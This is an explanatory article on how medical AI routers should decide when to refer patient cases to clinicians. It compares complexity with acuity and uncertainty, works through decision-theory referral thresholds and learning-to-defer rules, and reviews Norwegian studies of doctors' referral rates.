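# When a medical AI system should refer a case to a clinician: triage by case complexity

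## Routing a patient case by complexity

Complexity routing divides medical work between software and clinicians. A system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads a patient's message or record, estimates how complicated the case is, and either handles it alone or passes it to a clinician. Clinicians are scarce and many of the cases that reach them are simple, so software that could pick out the simple ones would leave clinicians more time for other patients. However, it is unclear whether complexity is the right basis for sorting cases.

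A complex case can be less urgent than one that looks simple. Suppose a woman with diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease asks for a routine renewal of her tablets and feels no different from last month. Her case can wait. A healthy man of 30 whose calf has been sore since a long flight asks which stretches would help, but he may need care sooner. Calf pain after hours of sitting still is sometimes a sign of deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein that can break loose, lodge in the lungs and kill the patient.

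### The path of one case

At intake, the system collects the facts of the case. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a system for sending patients to the right specialist. Fixed rules move the conversation from stage to stage, LLMs handle the language, and the system watches for signs of a critical condition throughout. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) lists CLARITY among the systems already deployed.

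Every later step in triage depends on intake. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients directly, sets the standard for good triage at two or three targeted questions before any recommendation. Agents tended to skip those questions when a request sounded administrative. They processed "refill my medication" as paperwork, even for patients on complicated drug regimens. The renewal patient is in that situation. Asking whether her ankles have swollen, or whether she has started sleeping propped up on pillows, might reveal that her request is not routine.

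The software then attaches a complexity label. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) labelled questions low, moderate or high, and used the label to set how many AI agents worked on each one. A system that treats patients can use the label for a more consequential decision, whether a person looks at the case.

On an automated pathway, software answers or acts and no clinician reviews the case before the result reaches the patient. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, distinguishes this from a more cautious arrangement in which agents prepare orders, messages and referrals but a clinician must sign each one. It predicts that agents will later carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps on their own. Renewing a stable patient's tablets is an obvious candidate for pre-approval.

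Some designs put several layers of software between the patient and the clinician. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes cheap models for routing, mid-priced ones for broad screening and the most capable ones for ambiguous or risky cases, with human reviewers for cases that remain high-risk or unresolved. This is meant to limit false alarms, since reviewers who receive too many of them stop being useful. The drawback is that a case cleared by an early layer may never reach the stronger models or a human reviewer.

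At the end of the path, the patient gets an answer or is referred to a clinician. Follow-up comes next and includes advice on when to come back, a message two days later, and a check that the patient attended the appointment. On the automated pathway, this step is more important than it seems.

### Four properties that one label can hide

Here, complexity means how many interacting problems, specialties and decisions a case involves. *Evaluation of Complexity Measurement Tools for Correlations with Health-Related Outcomes* reports that there is no established definition. In *What makes patients in primary care complex?*, Braspenning, van den Kieboom and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and presented the results to four general practitioners and a practice nurse. They concluded that complexity arises when medical, social and behavioural factors occur together and interact. Counting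 diagnoses misses much of this complexity. In the 51 Ontario interviews reported in *The mismeasurement of complexity*, care providers found patients challenging more because of their socio-economic status than because of their medical problems alone.

Still, a patient's diseases and treatments can interact. *Advancing multimorbidity management in primary care* cites a study of 12 British clinical guidelines, centred on type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression, that found 48 possible serious interactions between one disease and the treatment for another. The renewal patient may have two of those three conditions, and her kidneys may now clear some drugs more slowly, so a dose that suited her last year may be too high.

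Acuity is how soon a patient needs care to avoid serious harm, and it can change while complexity stays the same. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, an AI agent that reads blood pressure, oxygen and weight measurements from patients' homes. Sentinel sorts readings by urgency: contact within an hour, contact within a day, review within 14 days, or no action. Its prompt forbids it to escalate a case only because the patient has many coexisting illnesses, if nothing suggests acute instability. The median patient in the study had 19 recorded diagnoses, so referring on complexity would have meant referring almost every patient every day.

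Diagnostic uncertainty is how far the available information leaves open what is wrong. Doctors meet it constantly, yet Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, describe its measurement as poorly understood. The renewal patient presents little of it, since her diagnoses are known. The man with the sore calf presents a lot, and no amount of typing will remove it, because telling a strain from a clot takes an examination and often a blood test or an ultrasound scan. (Uncertainty is not danger either. A rash can have five possible causes, all harmless.)

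The last property is the system's competence on this kind of case, which depends on the system as well as the patient. A general impression of the system's quality is a poor guide to that competence. In *PatientAgentBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks and 95% of the workflow checks but only 36% of the triage checks, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of the triage checks. Competence also affects complexity, since Braspenning and colleagues count the clinician's own experience among the things that make a patient complex. A case that is hard for a doctor may not be hard for software, and vice versa. Software can plausibly do well at checking a long drug list against dozens of known interactions, provided it has the record, but it cannot physically examine a patient's calf.

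| | Renewal patient | Calf-pain patient |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | High: three diseases and their drugs interact | Low: one complaint, no medical history |
| Acuity | Low, as long as she is stable | Possibly high |
| Diagnostic uncertainty | Low | High until someone examines the leg |
| Competence of a text-based system | Depends on access to her record and recent kidney tests | Limited: the deciding evidence is physical |

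A router that goes by complexity sends her to a doctor and keeps him. One that goes by acuity could do the opposite.

### Where the three levels come from

American medical billing has long used the grades low, moderate and high. US doctors can set the charge for a visit by the level of medical decision making it involved. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), that level depends on the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk of complications from managing the patient. Each of these three components is graded straightforward, low, moderate or high, and a visit qualifies for a level when two of the three reach it. Straightforward means roughly one minor problem. AAFP coding advice ties the three grades above it to visit levels 3, 4 and 5.

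The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes. According to the AMA's *How the 2023 CPT code set will help cut administrative burdens*, the previous guidelines had been in use for a quarter of a century. The current rules applied first to office visits and, from 2023, also to emergency departments, hospital wards and nursing homes.

The billing scale is an awkward guide to routing because the clinician assigns the level after doing the work, whereas a router has to estimate it beforehand. The scale also grades the visit rather than the patient, so very different patients can get the same grade. The AAFP advises leaving out problems that another clinician manages exclusively. Suppose a cardiologist looks after the renewal patient's heart and a kidney specialist her kidneys, and she asks her family doctor only for diabetes tablets. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *2023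 CPT E&M Inpatient & Outpatient Level of Medical Decision Making (MDM)*, a summary of the rules, lists one stable chronic illness as a low-level problem. It lists one acute, uncomplicated illness or injury at the same level, and a doctor who took the sore calf for a strain would record it that way.

The MDAgents scale resembles the billing scale, and both place stable chronic illness in the low tier. MDAgents cites clinical research on acuity, coexisting illness and severity rather than billing rules, so its complexity label combines several properties.

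Emergency departments developed a different kind of scale because they needed to decide which patients to see first. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. A nurse considers, in order, whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, whether the situation is high-risk, how many kinds of resource (such as laboratory tests or scans) the patient will need, and whether the vital signs call for a more urgent level. The answers give a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Many departments had previously used three-level scales, and nurses who switched reported that five levels conveyed a patient's acuity better. Unlike the American index, the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also specify how long a patient can wait to see a doctor.

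The handbook's practice cases include close matches for the two patients. A 45-year-old whose lower leg has been painful and swollen since a 12-hour car trip gets level 3. A 42-year-old without symptoms who has lost an inhaler and needs a new prescription gets level 5. The order is sensible, but it shows that even the standard acuity scale takes some account of complexity. Below level 2, the index ranks patients by the resources they are expected to need. The swollen leg needs two, a blood test and a vascular scan, while the prescription needs none.

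### Counting the errors

A router can make two kinds of error. A missed referral leaves a case that needed a clinician on the automated pathway, and an unneeded referral sends a clinician a case that the software could have handled safely. The corresponding errors in judging urgency are under-triage and over-triage, which assign a case a lower or higher level of urgency than it warrants. Decision theory addresses how to weigh the consequences of each error, and so how many of one are worth accepting to avoid the other.

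Three measures describe how often these errors happen. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a clinician that the system refers. Specificity is the share of cases not needing one that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of referred cases that really needed referral. Kim and colleagues give enough counts for Sentinel to work all of them out. A panel of clinicians voted on 467 readings and judged that 104 needed action within a day. Sentinel flagged 92 of those, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It left alone 311 of the other 363, a specificity of 85.7%, and so raised 52 alarms that the panel would not have. Of its 144 alarms, then, 92 were right, which is a positive predictive value of 64%. (The panel's vote was the yardstick here, not what later happened to the patients.)

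Unlike the other two measures, positive predictive value depends directly on how common serious cases are:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In Sentinel's test, 22% of readings needed action. At the same sensitivity and specificity, if only 1% of patients needed a clinician, the positive predictive value would fall to about 6%, or one useful referral in 17. A developer who tests a router on a set of cases with many emergencies will therefore get a higher positive predictive value than the router would have in a population where emergencies are rare.

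Human triage also has a low predictive value when the outcome is rare. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels nurses assigned with the care patients went on to receive in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They classed 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. For identifying patients who needed a critical intervention, the top two levels had a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%. Given how many visits nurses put in those levels, the positive predictive value was about 11%. It is low because critical interventions are rare and level 2 is meant for patients who might deteriorate, most of whom will not, so it is not a sign of careless nursing. The sensitivity is more troubling, since it means that about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention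 were first given a middling or low priority.

Sax and colleagues also found some evidence for considering complexity. Patients with a heavy burden of other illnesses had a 22% higher risk of under-triage than those with a light one, and patients on insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk. The renewal patient is not urgent today, but if she becomes urgent, people will be more likely to underestimate how urgent her case is.

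### Routing errors and diagnostic errors

A diagnostic error is a wrong conclusion about what the patient has, while a routing error is a wrong decision about who should handle the case. A routing error can happen even when the advice is sound. Suppose the software's advice to the man with the sore calf is that he probably has a strain, that a clot is possible, and that he should see a doctor if the leg swells. That advice is defensible, but he needed someone to examine the leg, and now nobody will unless he arranges it himself. If the software instead assigns a high probability to a strain but refers him anyway because of the flight, a doctor will examine the leg and can correct the diagnosis if it is wrong.

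A missed referral removes that second look. An under-triaged patient in an emergency department waits too long, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns that the delay raises the chance of serious harm or death. But a nurse can raise his triage level if he gets worse, and a clinician will eventually see him unless he leaves. A patient whom an automated system fails to refer has no clinician visit ahead, and only he is left to notice the mistake, just after the system has reassured him. Emergency under-triage rates are therefore a poor stand-in for the harm that missed referrals would do, because patients would be less safe at the same error rate.

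Clinicians can miss errors too. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* cites studies in which users accepted automated suggestions too readily or ignored them because of alert fatigue. A tired clinician may miss a clot that the system also missed, but referral at least gives the clinician a chance to catch it.

Missed referrals are also harder to detect than unneeded ones. Clinicians see the unneeded referrals and can count them, but a missed referral goes unnoticed unless the patient turns up in hospital and someone connects the two events. An operator can therefore estimate positive predictive value from the referred cases alone, but estimating sensitivity requires someone to review the cases the system judged safe to keep. If nobody does, developers will hear almost nothing but complaints about false alarms, and adjusting the system to satisfy them will make it refer less. Messaging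 the man two days later to ask about his leg is one of the few ways to find out that he should have seen a doctor.

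## Theory: at what risk to refer

Every router has a referral threshold, an estimated risk above which it refers a case, even if nobody chose it. Decision theory provides a way to work out what the threshold should be, given what happens to patients who are referred and patients who are not.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a case needs a clinician. Let B be the benefit of referring a case that needs one, compared with leaving it on the automated pathway. Let C be the loss from referring a case that does not, including the clinician's time, the patient's trip and any pointless tests. B and C have to be in the same unit, such as money or deaths per thousand patients.

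Nobody knows in advance which kind of case this is, so each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Referral brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and it pays when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is nine times C, the system should refer any case with a risk above 10%. If B is 99 times C, it should refer any case above 1%.

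The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked this out in the 1970s for a different decision, whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone healthy. This is the same as the formula above, with H in place of C.

B depends on how much a clinician can change the outcome, so even a deadly disease can have a small B if treatment does little for it. Complexity is not in the formula, but it can matter indirectly. Interacting diseases may raise p. They may also raise C, because a clinician takes longer over a complicated record, and a higher C is a reason to refer less.

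Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, worked through a case much like that of the man with the sore calf. The patient may have a deep vein thrombosis, and the doctor must decide whether to give blood-thinning drugs. Habbema estimated that an untreated clot kills 10% of patients in the short term and a treated one 2%, while the drugs kill 1% of patients who never had a clot. B is therefore 8 percentage points and C is 1, which puts the threshold at one in nine, or 11%.

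Referral is a milder step than treatment, though. A doctor who sees the man will test him first and give him the drugs only if he has a clot. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers testing with two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Habbema calculated both for venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye, assuming that it kills 0.2% of patients. The test is worthwhile when 8% × p is more than 0.2%, which means when p is above 2.5%, and it stops being worthwhile when p is above 80%.

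A risk of 2.5% justifies testing the man, but giving him the drugs without the test would require a risk of 11%. Ultrasound has since made the test practically harmless, which lowers the testing threshold further. A developer who used the treatment threshold for referrals would build a router that refers too few people.

### Deferring when the model is unsure

In computer science, C. K. Chow's 1970 rule covers a program that can either classify a case or decline to. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give a simple version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a fixed penalty c, which is less than 0.5. If the program gives its likeliest answer a probability of 85%, answering has an expected penalty of 0.15. The program should decline whenever that expected penalty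 is at least c, which means whenever its top probability is at most 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

In this form, Chow's rule treats every mistake as equally serious, which suits medicine poorly. Suppose a model gives the sore calf a 92% chance of being a strain and an 8% chance of being a clot. With c at 0.1, the rule has the model answer "strain", because 92% is above 90%. On Habbema's figures, the man should have a test, because 8% is well above the 2.5% threshold. The rule can also defer needlessly. If a rash has five harmless, equally likely causes, the model's top probability is 20%, so it defers even though a clinician could do nothing useful with the case.

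The remedy is to penalize some mistakes more than others. When the penalty for mistaking a clot for a strain is many times the penalty for the reverse, an 8% chance of a clot is enough to trigger deferral. This gives the threshold formula again.

### Comparing the model with the clinician

A fixed cost of declining leaves out how good the clinician is at the case in hand. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel brought this in with *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced *learning to defer*, and Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with a training method that provably approaches the best division of cases as the data grow. The underlying rule is to defer a case when

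clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time < model's expected loss

Expected loss here is the sum of each possible mistake's probability multiplied by its harm. Chow's rule is the special case in which the clinician never errs and every mistake has a harm of 1. Habbema's 2.5% also fits, because testing exposes every patient to a 0.2% risk and spares those with a clot 8 percentage points of risk, so the two balance when the probability of a clot is 2.5%.

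The numbers in this table are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, to show how the rule behaves.

| Case | Model's expected loss | Clinician's expected loss | Clinician's time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet renewal, full record and recent kidney tests | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| Tablet renewal, no kidney tests on file | 9 | 3 | 2 | Refer |
| Sore calf after a flight | 8 | 1 | 1 | Refer |
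| Ordinary cold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Keep |

The two renewals are equally complex, but only the second goes to a doctor. In the first, the software checks the drug list slightly better than a busy doctor would, so referring the case takes the doctor's time and makes the outcome worse. In the second, the software lacks a fact that the doctor can order a test for. The calf case is simple, but it goes to a doctor because the software cannot examine the calf. A complex case should go to a human only if the human does better on it by enough to justify the time.

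In the tests in *Predict Responsibly*, a model that had learned to defer was more accurate at each rate of deferral than one that abstained without accounting for the decision-maker's skill. The best versions also outperformed the decision-maker alone and a model alone.

The difficulty is knowing how well clinicians do on each kind of case. Hospitals do not usually have several doctors independently judge the same patient and then record who was right. Even for chest X-rays, where such data exist, Sun, Strong and Noble had to pool up to ten radiologists into one average reader (*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, 2026). For messages from patients, a developer would probably have to collect the data first.

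### When ranking by confidence helps

Without data on clinicians, a developer can fall back on the model's confidence, keeping cases above a confidence threshold and deferring the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out when this works. The relevant measure is *selective accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Raising the threshold does not necessarily increase selective accuracy.

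Suppose a model handles 100 cases itself. It is right on 95% of the 60 it is surest about and on 80% of the other 40, so its overall accuracy is 89%. Deferring the 40 raises accuracy on the remaining cases to 95%. If the model had instead been right on 98% of those 40, its overall accuracy would have been about 96%, and deferring them would have lowered accuracy on the remaining cases to 95%.

Doku calls a band of confidence an inversion zone if the model is more accurate in that band than on all the cases above it taken together, and proves that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. There are none if a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right than one with lower confidence, which is a stricter condition. A developer can check both conditions on cases the model has not seen, by sorting them into bands and by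 measuring the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy.

Both conditions held when Doku tried the method on 10,000 hospital stays, with a model that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. But the model was right on only 35% of stays overall, so few were safe to automate. At a confidence threshold of 0.6, it kept 8% of stays and was right on 86% of those. To reach 98.6% accuracy, it could keep only 0.9% of stays. A developer can use a good ranking to choose which cases to automate first, but very few may be worth automating.

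The conditions failed on film ratings. Doku trained a model on older ratings, tested it on newer ones, and measured confidence by how many past ratings the model had for each viewer and film. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the average error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. Tastes had changed, and the number of old ratings did not show where. Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not fix this. Measuring confidence by how much five copies of the model disagreed worked much better, though not perfectly.

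According to Doku, confidence based on the amount of past data works when the problem is too little data, but fails when the world has changed. With a rare disease, the model has seen few examples, so its confidence is low and it defers. With a new virus whose early symptoms resemble a cold, the model's confidence would be high because it has seen thousands of colds, but its answer would be wrong. The evidence is limited, because the failure was found mainly in a single set of film ratings, and nobody has yet shown the same pattern in patients' messages.

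Even a gate that meets both conditions raises only the accuracy on the cases the model keeps. In the example with 40 deferred cases, patients as a group gain only if clinicians get more than 80% of those 40 right. Accuracy also gives a missed clot the same weight as a misnamed rash.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose 10,000 people message a system in a month and 200 of them (2%) have something serious that needs a clinician. The developer can choose between two settings. The first has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so the system refers 180 of the 200 serious cases and 1,960 of the 9,800 others. The second is more cautious, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%, so the system refers 190 of the serious cases and 3,430 of the others. The table adds the two extremes.

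| Setting | Referrals | Serious cases missed | Extra referrals per further serious case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 200 | – |
| 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 2,140 | 20 | 12 |
| 95% sensitivity, 65% specificity | 3,620 | 10 | 148 |
| Refer everybody | 10,000 | 0 | 638 |

The first 180 serious cases are cheap to find, at 12 referrals each. The next ten cost 148 each.

Positive predictive value obscures this jump because it averages over everyone referred. It falls only from 8.4% to 5.2% between the two settings, while the misses halve. A service should instead compare its threshold with the risk among the 1,480 people whom only the cautious setting refers, of whom ten (0.7%) are seriously ill. A service that refers at a 3% risk, as English guidance does for suspected cancer, would choose the first setting. One that puts B at 200 times C has a threshold of 0.5% and would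 choose the cautious setting, though it would still not refer everybody.

### When clinicians run out of time

We have assumed so far that every referral leads to an appointment. Suppose instead that clinicians can see only 2,500 of these people a month. The first setting refers 2,140, so clinicians can see them all. The cautious setting refers 3,620, so 1,120 are not seen that month. If clinicians see people in order of arrival, they see 69% of the referrals, including about 131 of the 190 serious cases referred. The other 59 are still waiting, and the system missed a further ten, so 69 seriously ill people do not see a clinician that month, compared with 20 at the less cautious setting.

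If the queue carries over, it grows by 1,120 people every month. After three months it holds about 40 days' work, which is too long a wait for a man with a clot in his leg.

Ordering the queue by risk avoids most of this. Clinicians would see everyone whom the first setting refers and then the 360 next most risky people, among whom there would be at least two or three more serious cases. In effect, capacity has set the threshold. To put this in the formula, let V be the good that the appointment would otherwise have done for the next person in line. Referral then pays when

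p > (C + V) ÷ (B + C)

When there are spare appointments, V is zero and the threshold stays the same. If B is 200 and C is 1, the threshold without a queue is 0.5%. If the appointment would otherwise have given someone else a net benefit of 5, V is 5 and the threshold rises to 3%.

Filling every appointment is also a mistake. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one clinician and patients who arrive at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) consultation lengths, where u is the share of the clinician's time in use. At 86%, roughly the load from the first setting, the average wait is about six consultations. At 95% it is 19, and at 99% it is 99. Waits are shorter with a large team, but they also climb steeply as the team nears its limit. Waiting also reduces B, and does so faster for cases of higher acuity.

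In the theory of abstention, the closest equivalent to a capacity limit is a cap on the share of cases a program may decline. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the rate of rejection below a set value. A cap protects clinicians from too many referrals, but it also makes the man's chance of an appointment depend on who else wrote in that week. The same calf symptoms could lead to a referral in June but not in January. An operator could exempt cases above some level of risk from the cap and find extra clinicians when referrals exceed it.

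### How far to trust the inputs

All of this requires p to be *calibrated*, meaning that among cases to which the model assigns a 5% risk, about 5% turn out to need a clinician. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. For example, a model that always outputs a quarter of the true risk ranks patients perfectly, but with a threshold of 2.5% it would not refer a patient whose true risk is 8%, because its output would be 2%.

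Low thresholds require accurate probabilities. In Doku's hospital test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 3 percentage points, and 7 points for patients with sparse records. Doku reasonably calls the overall figure well calibrated, but an error of that size in p would exceed a threshold of 2.5%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities by training classifiers to decide only which side of the threshold a case falls on, since a program that answers above 80% doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%.

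Doctors' estimates are not a safe replacement. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease in four written scenarios.

B and C are harder still, because people can disagree about them even when they have all the facts. Habbema's 11% threshold comes from a benefit-to-risk ratio of eight to one. If the true ratio could be anywhere from 15 to one down to five to one, the threshold could be anywhere from one in 16 to one in six. Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this, and in their version doubling the weight doubles the threshold. A company that pays for the clinicians and a patient who bears the risk of a miss have reasons to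 choose different values.

Nixon and colleagues think the formula never caught on mainly because it requires putting a number on every harm. They suggest starting from p instead and calculating (1 − p) ÷ p, which is how many times worse a missed case must be than an unneeded action to justify acting. In their example, a healthy woman of 40 with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so failing to treat her would have to be about 16 times worse than treating her needlessly. They judge that it is not that much worse, and would wait. The same calculation can reveal the values built into a router. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed referral is only nine times as bad as an unneeded one, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately.

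Defining which cases "need a clinician" can also go wrong, for example if a developer labels past cases by whether the patient was later hospitalized. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic formula fails when the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, because the outcome then counts twice, once in p and once in B. They correct this by using the risk of the outcome itself and acting when it exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If treatment harms 1% of patients and prevents 80% of bad outcomes, the threshold is 1.25%.

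Finally, the learning-to-defer rule assumes that the clinician's expected loss on a case does not depend on which other cases the system refers. That may be false. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that lay volunteers sorting deferred images did worse on whichever type was most common. If the mix of referrals affected clinicians' accuracy even slightly, that could undo the gain from a more cautious router. Suppose clinicians recognise 95% of the serious cases that reach them at the first setting, or 171 of 180. If the additional healthy people referred at the cautious setting lowered that rate to 90%, clinicians would recognise 171 of 190, no more than before, despite 1,480 extra referrals.

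## Observational studies of doctors' referral thresholds

Doctors decide many times a day whether to refer a patient. Few calculate a threshold first, but their records show roughly where their thresholds lie. Because some doctors refer far more readily than others, the records also give some idea of what happens to patients under different thresholds. It would make sense for a developer to copy what doctors do instead of arguing over the values of B and C if doctors behaved alike, or at least differed for good reasons.

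### Low and high referrers in Norway

Norwegians who fall ill when their general practitioner's office is closed can see a doctor at an out-of-hours service, who decides whether they need hospital care. In *The impact of variation in out-of-hours doctors' referral practices*, Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2023) linked hospital records to 2.58 million of these consultations from 2016 to 2018. They counted a referral whenever a patient entered hospital as an emergency within 24 hours. The 5,552 doctors referred an average of 110 patients per 1,000 consultations.

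Referral rates also depend on local conditions, such as distance to the hospital and how strictly nurses screen callers by phone. The researchers therefore divided each doctor's rate by the rate for the whole municipality, and used the result to sort the doctors into four equal groups. From lowest to highest, the groups referred 65, 94, 117 and 149 patients per 1,000 consultations.

High referrers sent in more patients with minor complaints. Their patients were 63% more likely than those of medium-low referrers to go to hospital and leave with a diagnosis of chest or throat pain, which means that the hospital found no specific disease, and 95% more likely to leave with a diagnosis of dizziness. But high referrers also sent in more patients with dangerous conditions. Their patients were 38% more likely to go to hospital and be diagnosed with a heart attack, 32% more likely for appendicitis,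 24% for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and 19% for stroke. These percentages are adjusted for patients' age, sex, previous illnesses and whether they came at night.

### Referrals per critical diagnosis

The study's counts show how many extra referrals accompanied each extra critical diagnosis. The table adds up the four dangerous conditions for each group.

| Doctors' referral group | Referrals per 1,000 consultations | Critical diagnoses per 1,000 | Extra referrals per extra critical diagnosis, compared with the row above |
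|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.7 | 3.9 | – |
| Medium-low | 94.0 | 5.5 | 19 |
| Medium-high | 116.9 | 6.4 | 24 |
| High | 149.0 | 7.8 | 24 |

The highest-referring group had about 84 more referrals and 3.8 more of the four critical diagnoses per 1,000 consultations than the lowest, or roughly 22 extra referrals per extra diagnosis. This ratio hardly worsens from the second step between groups to the third, so even the high referrers do not seem to have reached the point where further referrals lead to almost no critical diagnoses.

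These figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups' patients. Applying the study's adjusted relative risks to the medium-low group's rates gives about 24 referrals per diagnosis instead of 22, so adjusting for the differences the researchers measured changes the result little. The patients may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

The grouping also makes high referrers look somewhat better at finding critical illness than they are, because the same consultations determined both a doctor's group and the diagnoses counted in it. A doctor who happened to see several heart attacks moved up the ranking because of them. An extra diagnosis does not always save a patient, since some cases of appendicitis clear up without treatment.

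On the other hand, the four conditions are only some of the reasons to send someone to hospital. About 70 of the 84 extra referrals ended in diagnoses that the study does not break down, and some of those patients were presumably seriously ill. The figure of 22 is therefore rough, and could be too high or too low.

### What the death rates can show

Among patients whom the doctors did not refer, the 30-day death rate did not differ between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, because a study of this size should have shown a difference if low referrers had often sent home people who then died within weeks.

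The study could easily have missed smaller harms. If low referrers sent home all the patients who make up the gap of 3.8 critical diagnoses per 1,000, and one in ten of those patients died as a result, that would add about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 consultations. A slight difference in the patients' age or health could hide an increase that small. Some patients may also have got worse, gone back and reached hospital a day or two later, but the researchers did not track this. Someone who reaches hospital late with a stroke may survive but never walk normally again. Blinkenberg and colleagues think the overlooked cases probably did affect patients' health and long-term survival.

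The death rate among referred patients was about 10% lower for high referrers than for the medium-low group, but that is weak evidence that referral helped, because doctors who refer milder cases will have a lower death rate among their referred patients even if the hospital does nothing for them.

Svedahl, Pape and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at borderline cases and did find a difference in deaths. They studied 491,653 people aged 65 and over who contacted Norwegian out-of-hours services between 2008 and 2016. Doctors refer the sickest patients, so simply comparing referred patients with the rest would be misleading. In that comparison, referred patients had a 41% higher death rate over the first ten days.

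The researchers avoided this problem by using an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets a referral but does not otherwise affect the outcome. They used each doctor's tendency to refer, measured by how often the doctor referred other older patients he or she did not know. Patients seldom choose who is on duty, so two people in the same condition can get different decisions by chance. Among patients whose referral depended on the doctor's threshold, referral reduced the death rate by 47% over ten days and by 28% over six months. Both estimates are imprecise, and the six-month reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 46%.

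Lewis and Burton (2023), in *Understanding the consequences of GP referral thresholds*, find the analysis convincing but raise two problems. Nobody knows how many patients are borderline enough for the doctor's threshold to matter. The method also fails if the doctor's habits affect survival by another route, for example if doctors who refer readily also give better care in other ways. Even so, they suggest that out-of-hours doctors with low referral rates might refer slightly more often.

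The two Norwegian results are compatible. Most people who visit an out-of-hours service are in little danger whichever doctor they see, so the average death rate can stay flat even if some older patients die because they weren't referred. For the same reason, the overall death rate would be a poor way to check whether an automated pathway is safe.

### Why some doctors refer more

Ringberg, Fleten and colleagues (2013), in *High referral rates to secondary care by general practitioners in Norway*, had 44 GPs fill in a form after each of about 100 consecutive consultations. The doctors referred between 4% and 28% of their patients to specialists or hospitals. With so few consultations per doctor, chance alone would have produced rates from roughly 6% to 21% if they all had the same threshold, so the real differences between doctors are smaller than the observed range.

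The question of referral came up in 31% of high referrers' consultations, compared with 18% of low referrers'. When it came up, high referrers referred 67% of patients and low referrers referred 43%. A threshold applies only when someone has thought of referring, and low referrers thought of it less often, or at least recorded it less often. The equivalent failure in software would be to treat a message as administrative and never estimate the risk.

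The same doctors also rated nine possible reasons for each referral, and could agree with several. Ringberg, Fleten and Førde (2014), in *Examining the variation in GPs' referral practice*, report that the doctors considered 93% of the 595 referrals medically necessary. But high referrers gave avoiding an oversight as a reason for 32.7% of their referrals, compared with 11.9% for low referrers. The patient's wishes played a part in 44% of referrals.

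Experience tends to lower referral rates. In the out-of-hours study, after adjustment for other differences, doctors with fewer than 150 consultations over the three years were about 50% more likely than those with at least 800 to be in the highest-referring group rather than the lowest. Blinkenberg and colleagues conclude that health services should accept higher referral rates from less experienced doctors. Their conclusion agrees with the learning-to-defer rule, under which a decision-maker who is worse at a kind of case should pass on more cases of that kind.

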